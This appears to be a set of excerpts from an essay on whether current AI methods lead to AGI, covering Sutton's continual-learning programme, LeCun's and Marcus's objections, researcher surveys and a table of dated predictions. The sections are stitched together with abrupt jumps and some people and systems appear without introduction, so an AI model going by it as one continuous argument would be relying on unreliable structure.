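Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay arguing that general methods able to use growing amounts of computing beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Supporters of scaling often quote it, but Sutton thinks language models cover only about a quarter of intelligence. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, describe Oak Lab, a company they founded to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

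They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Any model of the world is therefore an approximation, and it has to keep changing as the agent meets new parts of the world. A language model with fixed weights stops changing when its training ends. In the claims office, last year's training data could not include a type of fraud invented next month.

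This is a strong argument for continual updating, but it doesn't show that the updates must go into the weights, because a memo in the context window can also describe a new fraud. Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind his group's continual backpropagation. The published method resets a few of a network's least-used units so that the network can keep learning new things, which is a different problem from keeping old abilities. Oak Lab wants to build a system with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, but it hasn't built one yet.

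Besides arguing that errors compound, LeCun objects that predicting text doesn't teach a system how the physical world behaves. The best evidence Khoja and Hiscott give for this objection is IntPhys 2, a test from LeCun's former employer, Meta, in which models watch videos and judge whether the events are physically possible. In late 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott reply that general progress tends to raise scores on such tests too. Even if LeCun is right, the weakness would hold back robots much more than agents that write software or prove theorems.

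Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks don't reliably apply what they learn to cases unlike their training data. He thinks they need to be combined with symbolic systems, which work with explicit rules and variables. Astra's behaviour on ARC-AGI-3 partly supports him, because symbols helped it with unfamiliar problems. It kept track of the games in a compact algebraic shorthand, and when ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote separate programs for solving the maze, fighting the guards and predicting the patrols. But Astra devised the shorthand and programs itself, whereas Marcus had expected that engineers would have to build symbolic machinery into the system.

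### What researchers say in surveys

The most quoted survey on scaling comes from a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The question wasn't about dates, so the answers don't show that most experts think AGI is far away, though people often cite them as evidence of that. Khoja, for example, thinks continual learning needs a breakthrough, so he could have answered "unlikely", yet he gives AGI an even chance by 2028. The phrase "current AI approaches" was also unclear because reasoning models had only just appeared, and some respondents may have counted them as a current approach and others as a new one. The respondents also weren't a random sample of AI researchers.

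Wording matters just as much in surveys about dates. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when it would be possible to automate every occupation fully, and the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Because such similar questions produced answers 69 years apart, neither date deserves much trust. Both surveys are also too old to show what researchers think after the results of 2026.

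### How dated predictions have done

| Who and when | Prediction | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning "is hitting a wall" | Wrong about test scores, which rose enormously; unreliability, one of his main complaints, remains |
| Dario Amodei, 2024 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 | Not yet; in November METR found that AI couldn't make the most important contributions to training by itself |
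| Dwarkesh Patel, June 2025 | Nobody will solve continual learning within a few years | Still standing, but most of the period is left |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, September 2025 | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in many fields by the end of 2026 or 2027 | Open; strong in mathematics, much weaker in open-ended research |
| Adam Khoja, October 2025 | 50% chance of a score above 95% on the AGI scale by the end of 2028 | Too early to judge |
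| ARC Prize, before March 2026 | Efficiency will still separate people from AI on ARC-AGI-3 | Wrong within six months |

The prediction most relevant to the remaining limits is from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who said that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Whether he turns out to be right will depend on what one counts as a satisfying solution.

If it means a widely used model whose weights keep improving from its own work, nothing in the public record suggests that Douglas was right. In October, leading agent products still stored what they learned as notes and skills. On a looser reading, an agent with fixed weights would only have to get steadily better at a job. The newest models improve with practice at Epoch AI's card game, which is real progress towards that, but they level off too early for this to count as steady learning on the job.

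Douglas may have known of work that Anthropic hasn't published, and an unreleased system could still show that he was right about the research. But an employer who had planned on having such an agent by the end of 2026 would still not have one.
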